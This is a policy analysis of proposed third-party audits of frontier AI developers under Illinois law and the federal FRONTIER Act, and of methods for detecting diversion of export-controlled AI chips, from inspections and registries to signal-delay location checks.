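In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that would go considerably further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would separate two assessments that Illinois combines. Large developers would undergo compliance audits to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. For the very largest developers, a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would also continuously assess whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

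| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered (all above 10²⁶ operations) | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
| Main question | Did the developer obey the law's framework section? | Did it follow its own framework? | Do its framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
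| Who may do the work | Any competent third party | Any competent third party | A private body with a federal licence |
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Who can see the full report | No explicit right for the state | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General |

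*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, puts the top tier at roughly five companies. It also notes that any developer past the compute threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, even with no sales. That closes a gap in the June draft of the bill. But a laboratory that spent billions of investors' dollars and sold almost nothing would still escape both the audit and the IVO, because both tiers have a revenue test as well as a spending test. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

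The compliance audit resembles the Illinois one, with the same bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on results. It improves on the Illinois audit because the auditor could ask for access to staff and systems as well as documents, and because the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks. A company therefore could not pass by writing a vague framework and following it.

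The bill is less clear about who would see the audit report. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted version. A later clause requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions, which would include the audit report. Congress should make the two clauses consistent.

#### What an IVO would judge

An IVO would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. A private assessor would find this test very hard to apply, because there is no accepted method for comparing, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of an engineered pandemic. On a literal reading, a company could also pass by making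 its model more useful without making it any safer.

Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, thinks legislators should first define what any audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act instead lets each licence applicant propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate.

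The reporting procedure is better designed. The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not soften a draft before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge whether those plans were adequate. If the IVO learned that an earlier finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. It would also have to describe any material limits on its access.

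#### Getting and losing a licence

To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would write the detailed rules within 180 days of the act becoming law. The rules would have to require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. The lead assessor would certify in every report that the IVO had no conflict of interest.

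But the bill leaves the meaning of "conflict of interest" to those regulations. The bill itself sets no limit on how much of an IVO's income may come from one developer, no waiting period for staff who move between the two, and no maximum term. Because an IVO would have about five possible clients, these details would largely determine how independent it could be.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding that:

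- the IVO's plan was materially misleading;
- it had strayed from the plan so far that it could no longer do its job properly;
- it had lost its independence from the industry;
- its methods had become obsolete;
- it had broken its duties under the act;
- a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation.

An IVO could defend itself against the last of these by showing that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a reason to speak up early, when the usual incentive is to stay quiet. It might also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

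The licence matters all the more because the bill would protect IVOs from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations would take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt any of them. But financial auditors are careful partly because investors can sue them, and an IVO would face much less legal risk for a sloppy assessment.

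The bill would also let the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This is the nearest thing in either law to the repeat readings in Gujarat. The text doesn't require a different IVO to do the repeat, and an IVO that checks its own work is unlikely to find much wrong with it. A regulation could add that requirement in one sentence.

Finally, Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would review the market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, compare their capacity with demand, look for barriers to new entrants, and report any threats to the IVOs' independence.

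#### The November revision

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations for third-party audits of catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws this clause targets, so the bill could end the first state audit requirement before anyone had carried out an audit under it.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's reporting that the new version would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little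 human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. If the revision passed, a developer might need an Illinois audit, a federal compliance audit and an IVO. One firm could perhaps do the first two together, since they cover similar questions.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

Neither design adopts the first changes made in Gujarat, which were to assign auditors randomly and pay them centrally. State legislators are starting to discuss the problem. At the panel Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said his colleagues were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, without expanding government.

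Random assignment would require little additional government administration. The Under Secretary already has to keep track of who holds a licence, and could draw an IVO for each developer from those without a conflict. Developers would reasonably object that an auditor might not understand their systems. The draw could be limited to IVOs with the right expertise, provided that developers don't decide what that expertise is. A bigger difficulty is the size of the market. If only three IVOs hold licences and one has a conflict, the developer knows that its auditor will be one of the other two. But it still couldn't dismiss an IVO for being strict, and the threat of dismissal is the main danger to an auditor's independence.

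Pooled fees are also practical. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the deepest audits is consistent with $5 million per company, so a pool covering five companies would need $25 million a year. A company that had just entered the top tier, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, would pay about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue. Illinois already plans to collect money this way. Levi and colleagues explain that the state can divide the cost of administering its law among the large developers, though legislators would need to extend that fee to cover the audits themselves.

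Whoever controls a pool may keep the fees too low, and an agency under pressure to save money would get shallow audits. The researchers in Gujarat avoided this by setting a fee that covered the real work. A law could do the same by tying the fee to the assurance level it requires.

Rotation also helps keep auditors independent. An auditor with a fixed, non-renewable term has less reason to please the client and knows that a successor will soon read its files. The drawback is that each new auditor may need months to learn a developer's infrastructure well enough to spot a flaw like the monitoring gap that METR found at Anthropic. Annual rotation would therefore remove auditors just as they became useful. A term of about three years, which the developer can't cut short, seems a reasonable compromise.

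Sarbanes-Oxley imposes a cooling-off period of one year before members of an audit team can take certain senior jobs at the client. A similar rule would be valuable in AI, because a frontier developer can offer evaluators far higher salaries, and an evaluator hoping for a job there may not want to embarrass future colleagues. Moves in the other direction also create conflicts of interest, since many of the best-qualified assessors used to work for the developers and some may still own shares in them. It would be better to bar these assessors from auditing their former employer for a few years and make them sell the shares than to ban all former employees, which would remove a large part of an already small workforce.

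A body that inspects auditors, like the PCAOB, can catch poor work that a firm might still produce even when it is assigned and paid centrally. But the body has to keep its plans from leaking, because surprise inspections work only if firms can't learn about them in advance. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from people who worked there or had recently left. KPMG staff then went back over the files for some of those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

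If legislators could make only one change to the FRONTIER Act's assessments, they should take the choice of IVO away from the developer. Assigning IVOs to developers would largely end the auditor's dependence on its client, which rotation and cooling-off periods only reduce. The bill's repeat checks would then be much more likely to keep IVOs honest.

### Licensed verifiers or government reviewers

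A simpler way to stop companies from choosing their auditors is to have the government do the auditing. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and doesn't think third-party audits are enough, according to Washington Examiner reporting relayed by the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would go further. It would test high-risk systems in isolated government facilities under a new authority funded by fees from AI companies.

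Supporters of private verifiers mostly cite their speed and expertise. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes IVOs as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likes that the FRONTIER Act would license organizations to judge a framework without writing detailed technical standards into the law. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, wants verifiers to compete and the government to be able to revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice. Private bodies can also pay more than the civil service and hire faster.

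The argument for competition among verifiers has a serious flaw, because they would compete for business from the companies they judge, as Gujarat's auditors did. Amuse on X, which is generally wary of government gatekeepers, concedes that a developer might shop for an agreeable evaluator, and suggests testing evaluators' performance periodically. Competition would do more good if the government were the customer, because verifiers would then compete to satisfy a buyer that wanted accurate findings.

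Government reviewers would have no client to lose, and they could use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a private firm can't easily get. But they would also answer to politicians, some of whom might want to hurry a favored company's model to market or delay a rival's. The FRONTIER Act would carry the same risk, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who grants and revokes the licenses.

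The two approaches fit together fairly well. Private teams, assigned by the government and paid from a pool, could do the long work inside each company, while government testers kept the classified evaluations and repeated a sample of the rest. Anthropic has circulated a bill that would move a little way in this direction. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each developer. Registration seems a weaker filter than a licence, though that would depend largely on what the department could require of applicants.

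### Too few auditors

All of these designs need trained assessors, and few exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on plans for a federal framework, warned that building a pool of certified assessors and the institutions to support them would take years. It was particularly worried that a federal law could displace state laws at once, while the assessors meant to replace them were still in training.

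The FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers a year to hire an IVO, but that year begins only when the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on work. If nobody qualified, the duty would never start. The Under Secretary would therefore face pressure to license somebody. If there were later only two or three IVOs, the Under Secretary would also face pressure not to revoke a licence, because the developers that IVO assessed might be unable to find another.

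Strict independence rules would shrink the supply of auditors further. The most experienced evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, have relied on the industry's goodwill, so an official could reasonably doubt their independence. Excluding all of them would leave mainly accounting and consulting firms, which know how to run an audit but often sell other services to the same technology companies. A better rule would admit experienced evaluators, require them to disclose past arrangements, and bar them from auditing developers with which they had recent ties.

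The bill would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same standards on qualifications, conflicts and confidentiality. This would help a small group that is excellent at testing cyberattack skills but couldn't audit a whole company. Amuse on X proposes that assessors publish their waiting times and that developers be able to take valid evidence from one evaluator to another. Both are good ideas for smaller developers, which can't keep a scarce assessor on retainer. Portable evidence would need some safeguards, because companies would otherwise carry over only the favorable results.

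Governments could also buy audits before they require them. A few paid trial assessments a year would give new firms experience and show officials which methods work. Virginia has started more cautiously, with a new law that directs officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations (IVOs) is feasible, according to DLA Piper.

### Who pays the advocates

Third-party auditing has unusually broad support. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo says both large developers and safety advocates support it. Some of these supporters would benefit from audits.

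Fathom's public work centers on the IVO model. When Brundage's institute, AVERI, launched in January 2026, it named Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems, among its funders. It also disclosed donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* lists AVERI among the organizations that support the FRONTIER Act, although AVERI wants the auditing provisions clarified. Because Fathom has helped fund AVERI, endorsements from the two are not fully independent.

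Developers have interests here too. Amuse on X relays the Washington Examiner's report that OpenAI's lobbyists back regulatory provisions in the bill. A company with billions in revenue can afford an IVO more easily than a challenger can, and may prefer choosing its own IVO to having a government reviewer assigned to it. OpenAI may also think the rules are sensible.

Advocates' funding does not make the case for auditing wrong, and most people who know enough to design an audit work somewhere in the field. The funding matters most when advocates advise on the details. When a prospective verifier argues against random assignment, or a developer argues for choosing its own independent verification organization (IVO), legislators should ask for evidence as good as that from the Gujarat study.

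## Tracing chips from factory to data centre

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many still get there. Moving a chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow is usually called diversion. Someone looking for a diverted chip starts with a sales record and an address the chip may never have reached, whereas an auditor of an AI developer knows where the developer is.

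### How many chips go missing

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, and the group is 90 per cent confident that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. (A newer, faster chip counts as more than one H100.) The median would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but roughly a third of China's.

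Epoch AI estimated smuggling using evidence from both ends of the route. At the export end, it added up the chips in cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of these came from two cases, one involving Super Micro's servers and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent.

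The estimated total depends heavily on the guessed detection rate. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, about 190,000 at 80 per cent, and 1.5 million at 10 per cent. Nobody can measure the rate directly, so Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch AI made an estimate based on sales in China by multiplying the number of vendors selling banned chips by the number of chips each sells in a year. This gave a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the estimate based on exports. The rough agreement is mildly reassuring, though both estimates drew on some of the same cases and news reports.

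The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, had already estimated the number for 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). Epoch AI's median for that year is 169,000. The medians are close partly because Epoch AI borrowed from the CNAS model of the Chinese market. Erich Grunewald co-wrote both the CNAS estimate and the two main proposals for chip checks discussed below. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources.

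According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs statistics show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but these seem unlikely to account for a sixfold gap.

Tracing individual shipments gives a far smaller number. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. As Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* points out, C4ADS counted only records that explicitly named the chips. Smugglers have a strong incentive to omit the name, so the count is probably too low.

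Nvidia long denied that its AI chips were being diverted. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times. He argued that the servers were too big and heavy to divert. That December the company called reports of smuggling schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over a scheme that allegedly sent 74 Nvidia servers to China. On 3 December Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

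### Checks before the sale

Overseers could check a chip at seven points between the foundry and the data centre. The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's effectiveness ratings where available. The ratings are their own judgments, which nobody has tested, and their discussion of costs is mostly qualitative.

| Check | Who performs it | Cost | Main weakness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry due diligence | Foundries, which report to BIS | Probably low, since there are few foundries | Covers who ordered a chip, not where it goes | None |
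| Know-your-customer check | The exporter or an accredited auditor | Moderate; software can do much of the screening | Ends at the sale; shell companies can hide the owner | Medium |
| Document tracing | The exporter, an auditor or BIS | Low for a small sample | Forged papers; the trail fades after resale | Low |
| Chip registry | BIS, using reports from sellers and owners | A database, and a report for each transfer | Owners can lie; foreign resellers may not report | None |
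| On-site inspection | BIS or an auditor | High in staff time and travel | Staged equipment; dishonest inspectors | High |
| Live video | BIS or an auditor, with help from site staff | Lower than a visit | Staged or AI-generated scenes | Medium |
| Random return request | BIS or an auditor picks the chip and the owner ships it | Secure storage and trained staff at US posts abroad | Needs a registry; owners may send a relabelled chip | High |

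Foundry due diligence is meant to stop a banned company from using a front to get its own chips made. In 2024 a chip that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo turned up inside a Huawei AI processor, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Under a US rule issued in January 2025, a foundry must presume that a chip made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption if a trusted company designed the chip, or if a trusted packager certifies, for example, that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports on certain designers. These checks don't cover an Nvidia chip that someone diverts after a lawful sale.

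The exporter then runs a know-your-customer check. It usually collects the buyer's name, address, incorporation date and financial statements, and may compare them with a business register. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to identify the buyer's ultimate owners and directors, record where it will install the chips, and screen everyone against US lists of restricted parties. Commercial software can search company filings for hidden links, but it will miss owners who don't appear in its data.

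Sometimes a seller could ask a much simpler question, such as what the buyer wants the chips for. In a case in Tampa, prosecutors allege that a company called Janford Realtor bought chips bound for China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, the firm had never completed a real-estate deal.

Electricity supply is another good test of whether a buyer can run the chips it orders. The buyer in the Super Micro case ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 80,000 chips. An H100 server with eight chips can draw about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 80,000 chips would need around 100 megawatts before cooling. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Officials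 told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed OBON lacked this much electrical capacity, since all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running.

Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". Young companies do order chips before they have somewhere to put them, but a seller can ask for the power contract, call the landlord, and ship the servers in stages as the building fills up. These checks take staff, and the New York Times found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees were on its trade compliance team.

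An independent auditor could check whether the exporter had made these inquiries. BIS could then compare the exporter's reports with licences and shipping records and look for large customers the exporter had not reported. Otherwise an exporter could avoid scrutiny by not disclosing that a customer had crossed the reporting threshold.

### Papers and serial numbers

An auditor can trace chips on paper by picking a random sample and checking each chip's records. The auditor compares the licence, invoice and purchase order with the declared end user, then checks the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the warehouse's receiving log. The parties, quantities and destinations should match across all of these documents. Language models could do much of this reading cheaply and flag odd entries. Some of the expensive shipments that C4ADS examined, for example, had no declared weight,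 insurance or freight cost, and their import values were suspiciously round.

Export papers can be forged, but genuine ones can be just as unhelpful. In a Los Angeles case, shipments left the United States with apparently valid paperwork for Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries did not require licences at the time. The paperwork did not show where the shipments would go next. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document checks are mostly useful for confirming that US companies and their subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers.

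Serial numbers have the same limit. After news reports that Nvidia servers made by Gigabyte had turned up in Shanghai, Gigabyte compared serial numbers and found that it had shipped the servers to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It could not establish how they got from there to China, according to Astera's *Gigabyte выяснила происхождение обнаруженных в Китае серверов Nvidia*. The serial numbers were still useful, because investigators then knew whom to ask.

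A chip registry, which records each chip's serial number, owner and location, would make this kind of search routine. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody in which the last registered holder is responsible for a diverted chip. Every company in the chain would then have a reason to check its buyer, and random audits would test whether the registry's entries were accurate.

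Export Compliance Daily (2025) describes a narrower proposal, under which companies would notify BIS within a month of starting any transaction that changed the ownership or location of more than 100 restricted items and involved a foreign party or place. The threshold spares small buyers but is easy to avoid by splitting shipments. In the Taiwanese case, the 74 servers allegedly travelled in groups of 50, 16 and 8, according to 24tv.ua's *Сотрудник Nvidia и 8 его сообщников контрабандой поставляли передовые ИИ-серверы в Китай*. A threshold that counted everything a buyer and its affiliates moved in a year would be harder to avoid.

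BIS already requires some of this information from foreign data centres that it has approved in advance as "validated end users", which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Extending the duty to other large owners would probably be the quickest way to start a registry. Resellers abroad would be harder to include without their governments' help. A smuggler could also keep reporting that a chip was in Malaysia long after it had left, so somebody has to check in person.

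### Looking at the chips

Before a visit, the inspector gets the export licence, a list of serial numbers and a map of the server racks. On site, the inspector counts the servers, examines a sample and photographs what is there. The inspector must choose the sample from the export records, because a sample chosen from the machines on site would not include any that are missing.

A surprisingly small sample is enough to find large-scale diversion. If 5 per cent of a site's servers are missing, a single random check has a 95 per cent chance of landing on one that is present. The chance that 59 checks all do so is:

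0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If 5 per cent of the servers are missing, 59 checks will find at least one missing server with about 95 per cent probability, and this number barely changes between a site with 2,000 servers and one with 20,000. If only 1 per cent are missing, the inspector needs 299 checks. These figures hold only if the inspector can recognise a fake. If fakes replace the missing 5 per cent and the inspector notices only half of those examined, the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 119.

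BIS has too few people to do this everywhere. As of early 2026, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and it carried out about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products. According to a summary by Salehi, a former inspector general of another federal agency, the Commerce Department inspector general's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS was not effectively monitoring certain checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong.

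Companies also carry out inspections. Nvidia requires in-person inspections for buyers of its high-end servers, but GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave these inspections to local salespeople, who are paid to sell. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

Live video lets an auditor inspect a site without travelling. Fixed cameras can watch the site continuously, or an employee can carry a camera and follow the auditor's directions. The auditor can make the feed harder to fake by asking the employee to do something unscripted, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack. A camera can also sign its footage with a key stored in its hardware, and fixed cameras can film each other so that nobody can cover one unseen. These measures don't help if the hardware on camera is a convincing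 dummy, which is even harder to recognise on a screen than in person.

Video and visits also cover only the places inspectors know about. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s partly because they concentrated on known facilities. So chip inspectors also need tips, trade data and customer records to find other sites.

Under a random return request, the owner sends the chip to the inspector instead. BIS or an auditor draws a serial number from the registry, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to meet the deadline. Data centres already replace failed chips, about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, so a few extra removals shouldn't be much of a burden. Removals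 may be more disruptive in Nvidia's newest racks, where several processors share a board.

The embassy needs a locked room and staff who can identify a chip. A dishonest owner might keep a few genuine chips in the country and relabel one with the requested number. Staff could detect this by powering up the chip and checking its attestation, a cryptographic proof of identity, since a new sticker doesn't change the key stored inside. Governments have not yet used return requests to enforce export controls, so a trial in two or three countries would be the sensible way to test whether the high rating is justified.

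### The dummy servers

The Super Micro case provides the most detailed public account of how people might deceive inspectors. The charges are allegations, and Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says it was deceived too.

The three accused are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

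*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) explains that, as the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits. According to the indictment, Chang responded by arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which made it look as though the buyer had enough data-centre space.

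In August 2025 the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the machines at the buyer's warehouse were non-working replicas. Sun allegedly sent photos and videos of the replicas to one auditor, who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the buyer, according to the indictment as quoted by the local broadcaster KEYT.

Before the Commerce Department came to inspect in December, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them onto some of the same replicas.

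EconoTimes reports that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026 and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large.

If the allegations are true, more of the same checks would not have helped. The auditors had a count, serial numbers, photographs, leases and an apparently cooperative customer. What they seem to have lacked was any evidence that the buyer and its friends inside Super Micro did not control. An inspection designed with this case in mind would differ in several ways:

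- Someone outside the sales chain would choose the inspector, who would accept no travel or hospitality from the buyer.
- The inspector would switch on randomly chosen machines and ask their chips for attestations. With 2,107 replicas on the floor, the first one would have been enough.
- The inspector would ask the landlord and the electricity supplier directly about the lease and the power use. Boxed servers draw no power, and thousands of expensive machines sitting in a warehouse months after delivery are suspicious even if they are real.
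- Companies and BIS would share photographs and serial numbers from past inspections, which would make it riskier to use the same replicas twice.

Short notice of visits would also help, because labelling thousands of replicas takes time. Checking the chips' location by signal delay could have raised an alarm between visits, since a replica can't respond to a message from a server.

### Accredited export auditors

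BIS could do such inspections well, but could not do very many. Onni Aarne and Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, propose that private firms do most of the inspecting. BIS would accredit the firms, and importers of certain classes of exports would have to hire one. BIS would also approve the auditor's plan for checking that the goods stayed with their authorized user. The auditor would report any evidence of a violation to BIS, and BIS could penalize an auditor that failed to carry out its plan.

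BIS could make an audit a condition of an export licence, or exempt some exports from licensing if an approved auditor monitors them. Both options require a rule that makes exporters get a licence. Until November 2026, most companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains. A new rule requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. These five countries are therefore an obvious place for BIS to introduce audits.

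Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months. To see what this demands, let *p* be the chance that inspectors would detect the diversion in any one month. If the months are independent, then:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶ = 0.95, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

Each month's inspections would have to cover sites holding about 39 per cent of the chips. Seventy visits could achieve this only if the chips were concentrated in relatively few sites. If a million chips were spread evenly across 2,000 sites, 70 visits would cover 3.5 per cent of them a month, and the chance of detection over six months would be only 19 per cent.

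But large data centres hold a great many chips. Suppose that 20 of them have 40,000 chips each and 200 smaller sites have 1,000 each, which again makes a million. Inspectors could visit all 20 large sites every month and still have 50 visits left, enough for a quarter of the small sites. Over six months, they would almost certainly visit the site of a chip recorded at a large data centre. For a small site, the chance would be 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82 per cent. Averaged over all the chips, that comes to:

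0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.82 ≈ 0.96

The calculation assumes that a visit reveals the diversion, but a sample of 59 servers could easily overlook a single missing machine. It also averages over random chips, and smugglers don't choose sites at random. They would prefer small sites, where a visit is less likely, or a new company with no history.

Auditors should therefore visit some sites more often than their size alone would justify. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) makes a similar argument about export audits in general, saying that easy, scripted audits of every distributor will barely affect diversion if a few bad actors account for most of it. Visiting each site on a fixed six-month schedule would need fewer inspections than random visits, but an owner could then safely sell the chips the day after the inspector left.

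The cost is low. Aarne and Grunewald estimate it at about $2.5 million a year for a million chips, or 0.005 per cent of their purchase value. At seventy visits a month, each visit would cost about $3,000. That looks low for travel, a day of testing and a careful report, although the researchers call their estimate an upper bound because auditors would find cheaper methods. Even at $30,000 a visit, the total would be about $25 million a year, or 0.05 per cent of the chips' purchase value. BIS would need an estimated 6 to 14 staff to supervise the programme, and could begin with three.

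### Would importers hire honest auditors?

The main weakness of the proposal is that the importer hires the auditor. A front company would look for a lax auditor on the list, and the results from Gujarat suggest that it would find one.

These auditors would depend less on any one client than auditors of frontier AI do, because they could work for many importers. Their work would also require less judgement, because they would be checking whether a server is in the building, and BIS can send someone else to confirm it. If BIS repeated 5 per cent of the inspections, it would make 42 visits a year for each million chips, a small addition to the 1,500 checks it already does.

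Still, experience in other industries is discouraging. The proposal mentions testing and certification companies such as TÜV as possible auditors. One TÜV company, TÜV Rheinland, audited a clothing factory in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh before it collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. After a complaint about the audit, a German government body recommended talks on reforming such audits, including whether factory owners should pay for them, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*.

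The proposal would also let manufacturers act as auditors. They know the hardware best, but they profit from chip sales, and Taiwanese prosecutors allege that an Nvidia manager authorized the release of the chips in the forklift case. BIS would do better to use manufacturers as technical advisers.

Aarne and Grunewald's estimate of audit costs works out at $2.50 per chip per year. Nvidia or a server maker could add five years of audit fees, or $12.50, to the price of a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars and pass the money to a fund. BIS would assign the auditors and pay them from the fund, much as in the Gujarat experiment, although Congress might have to authorize the fee.

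## Verifying a chip's location by signal delay

An inspector can confirm that a chip was in a building on the day of the visit. A regulator could check more cheaply, and repeat the check every hour, by sending the chip a message over the internet and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be close to the server that sent the message.

GPS might seem the obvious tool, but its civilian signals are unencrypted and easy to fake, and a chip deep inside a data centre may not receive them at all. Brass and Aarne compared the options in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* and found timing the most promising, because it is harder to fake than GPS or an internet address. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Aarne also co-wrote the proposal for accredited export auditors.)

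### From a reply to a distance

The method relies on "landmarks", which are ordinary servers in known, well-guarded places. One check goes roughly like this:

1. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer stores a private key inside it and keeps a record of the matching public key.
2. A landmark sends the chip a random number, which nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. Most AI chips can't run this exchange alone, so the server's main processor passes the messages along. It must not be able to sign them itself.
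4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered.
5. The landmark repeats the test, perhaps 20 times, and keeps the fastest reply. Congestion can slow a message down but can't speed it up.
6. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

The details about relaying and repetition come from an undated technical note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven academics.

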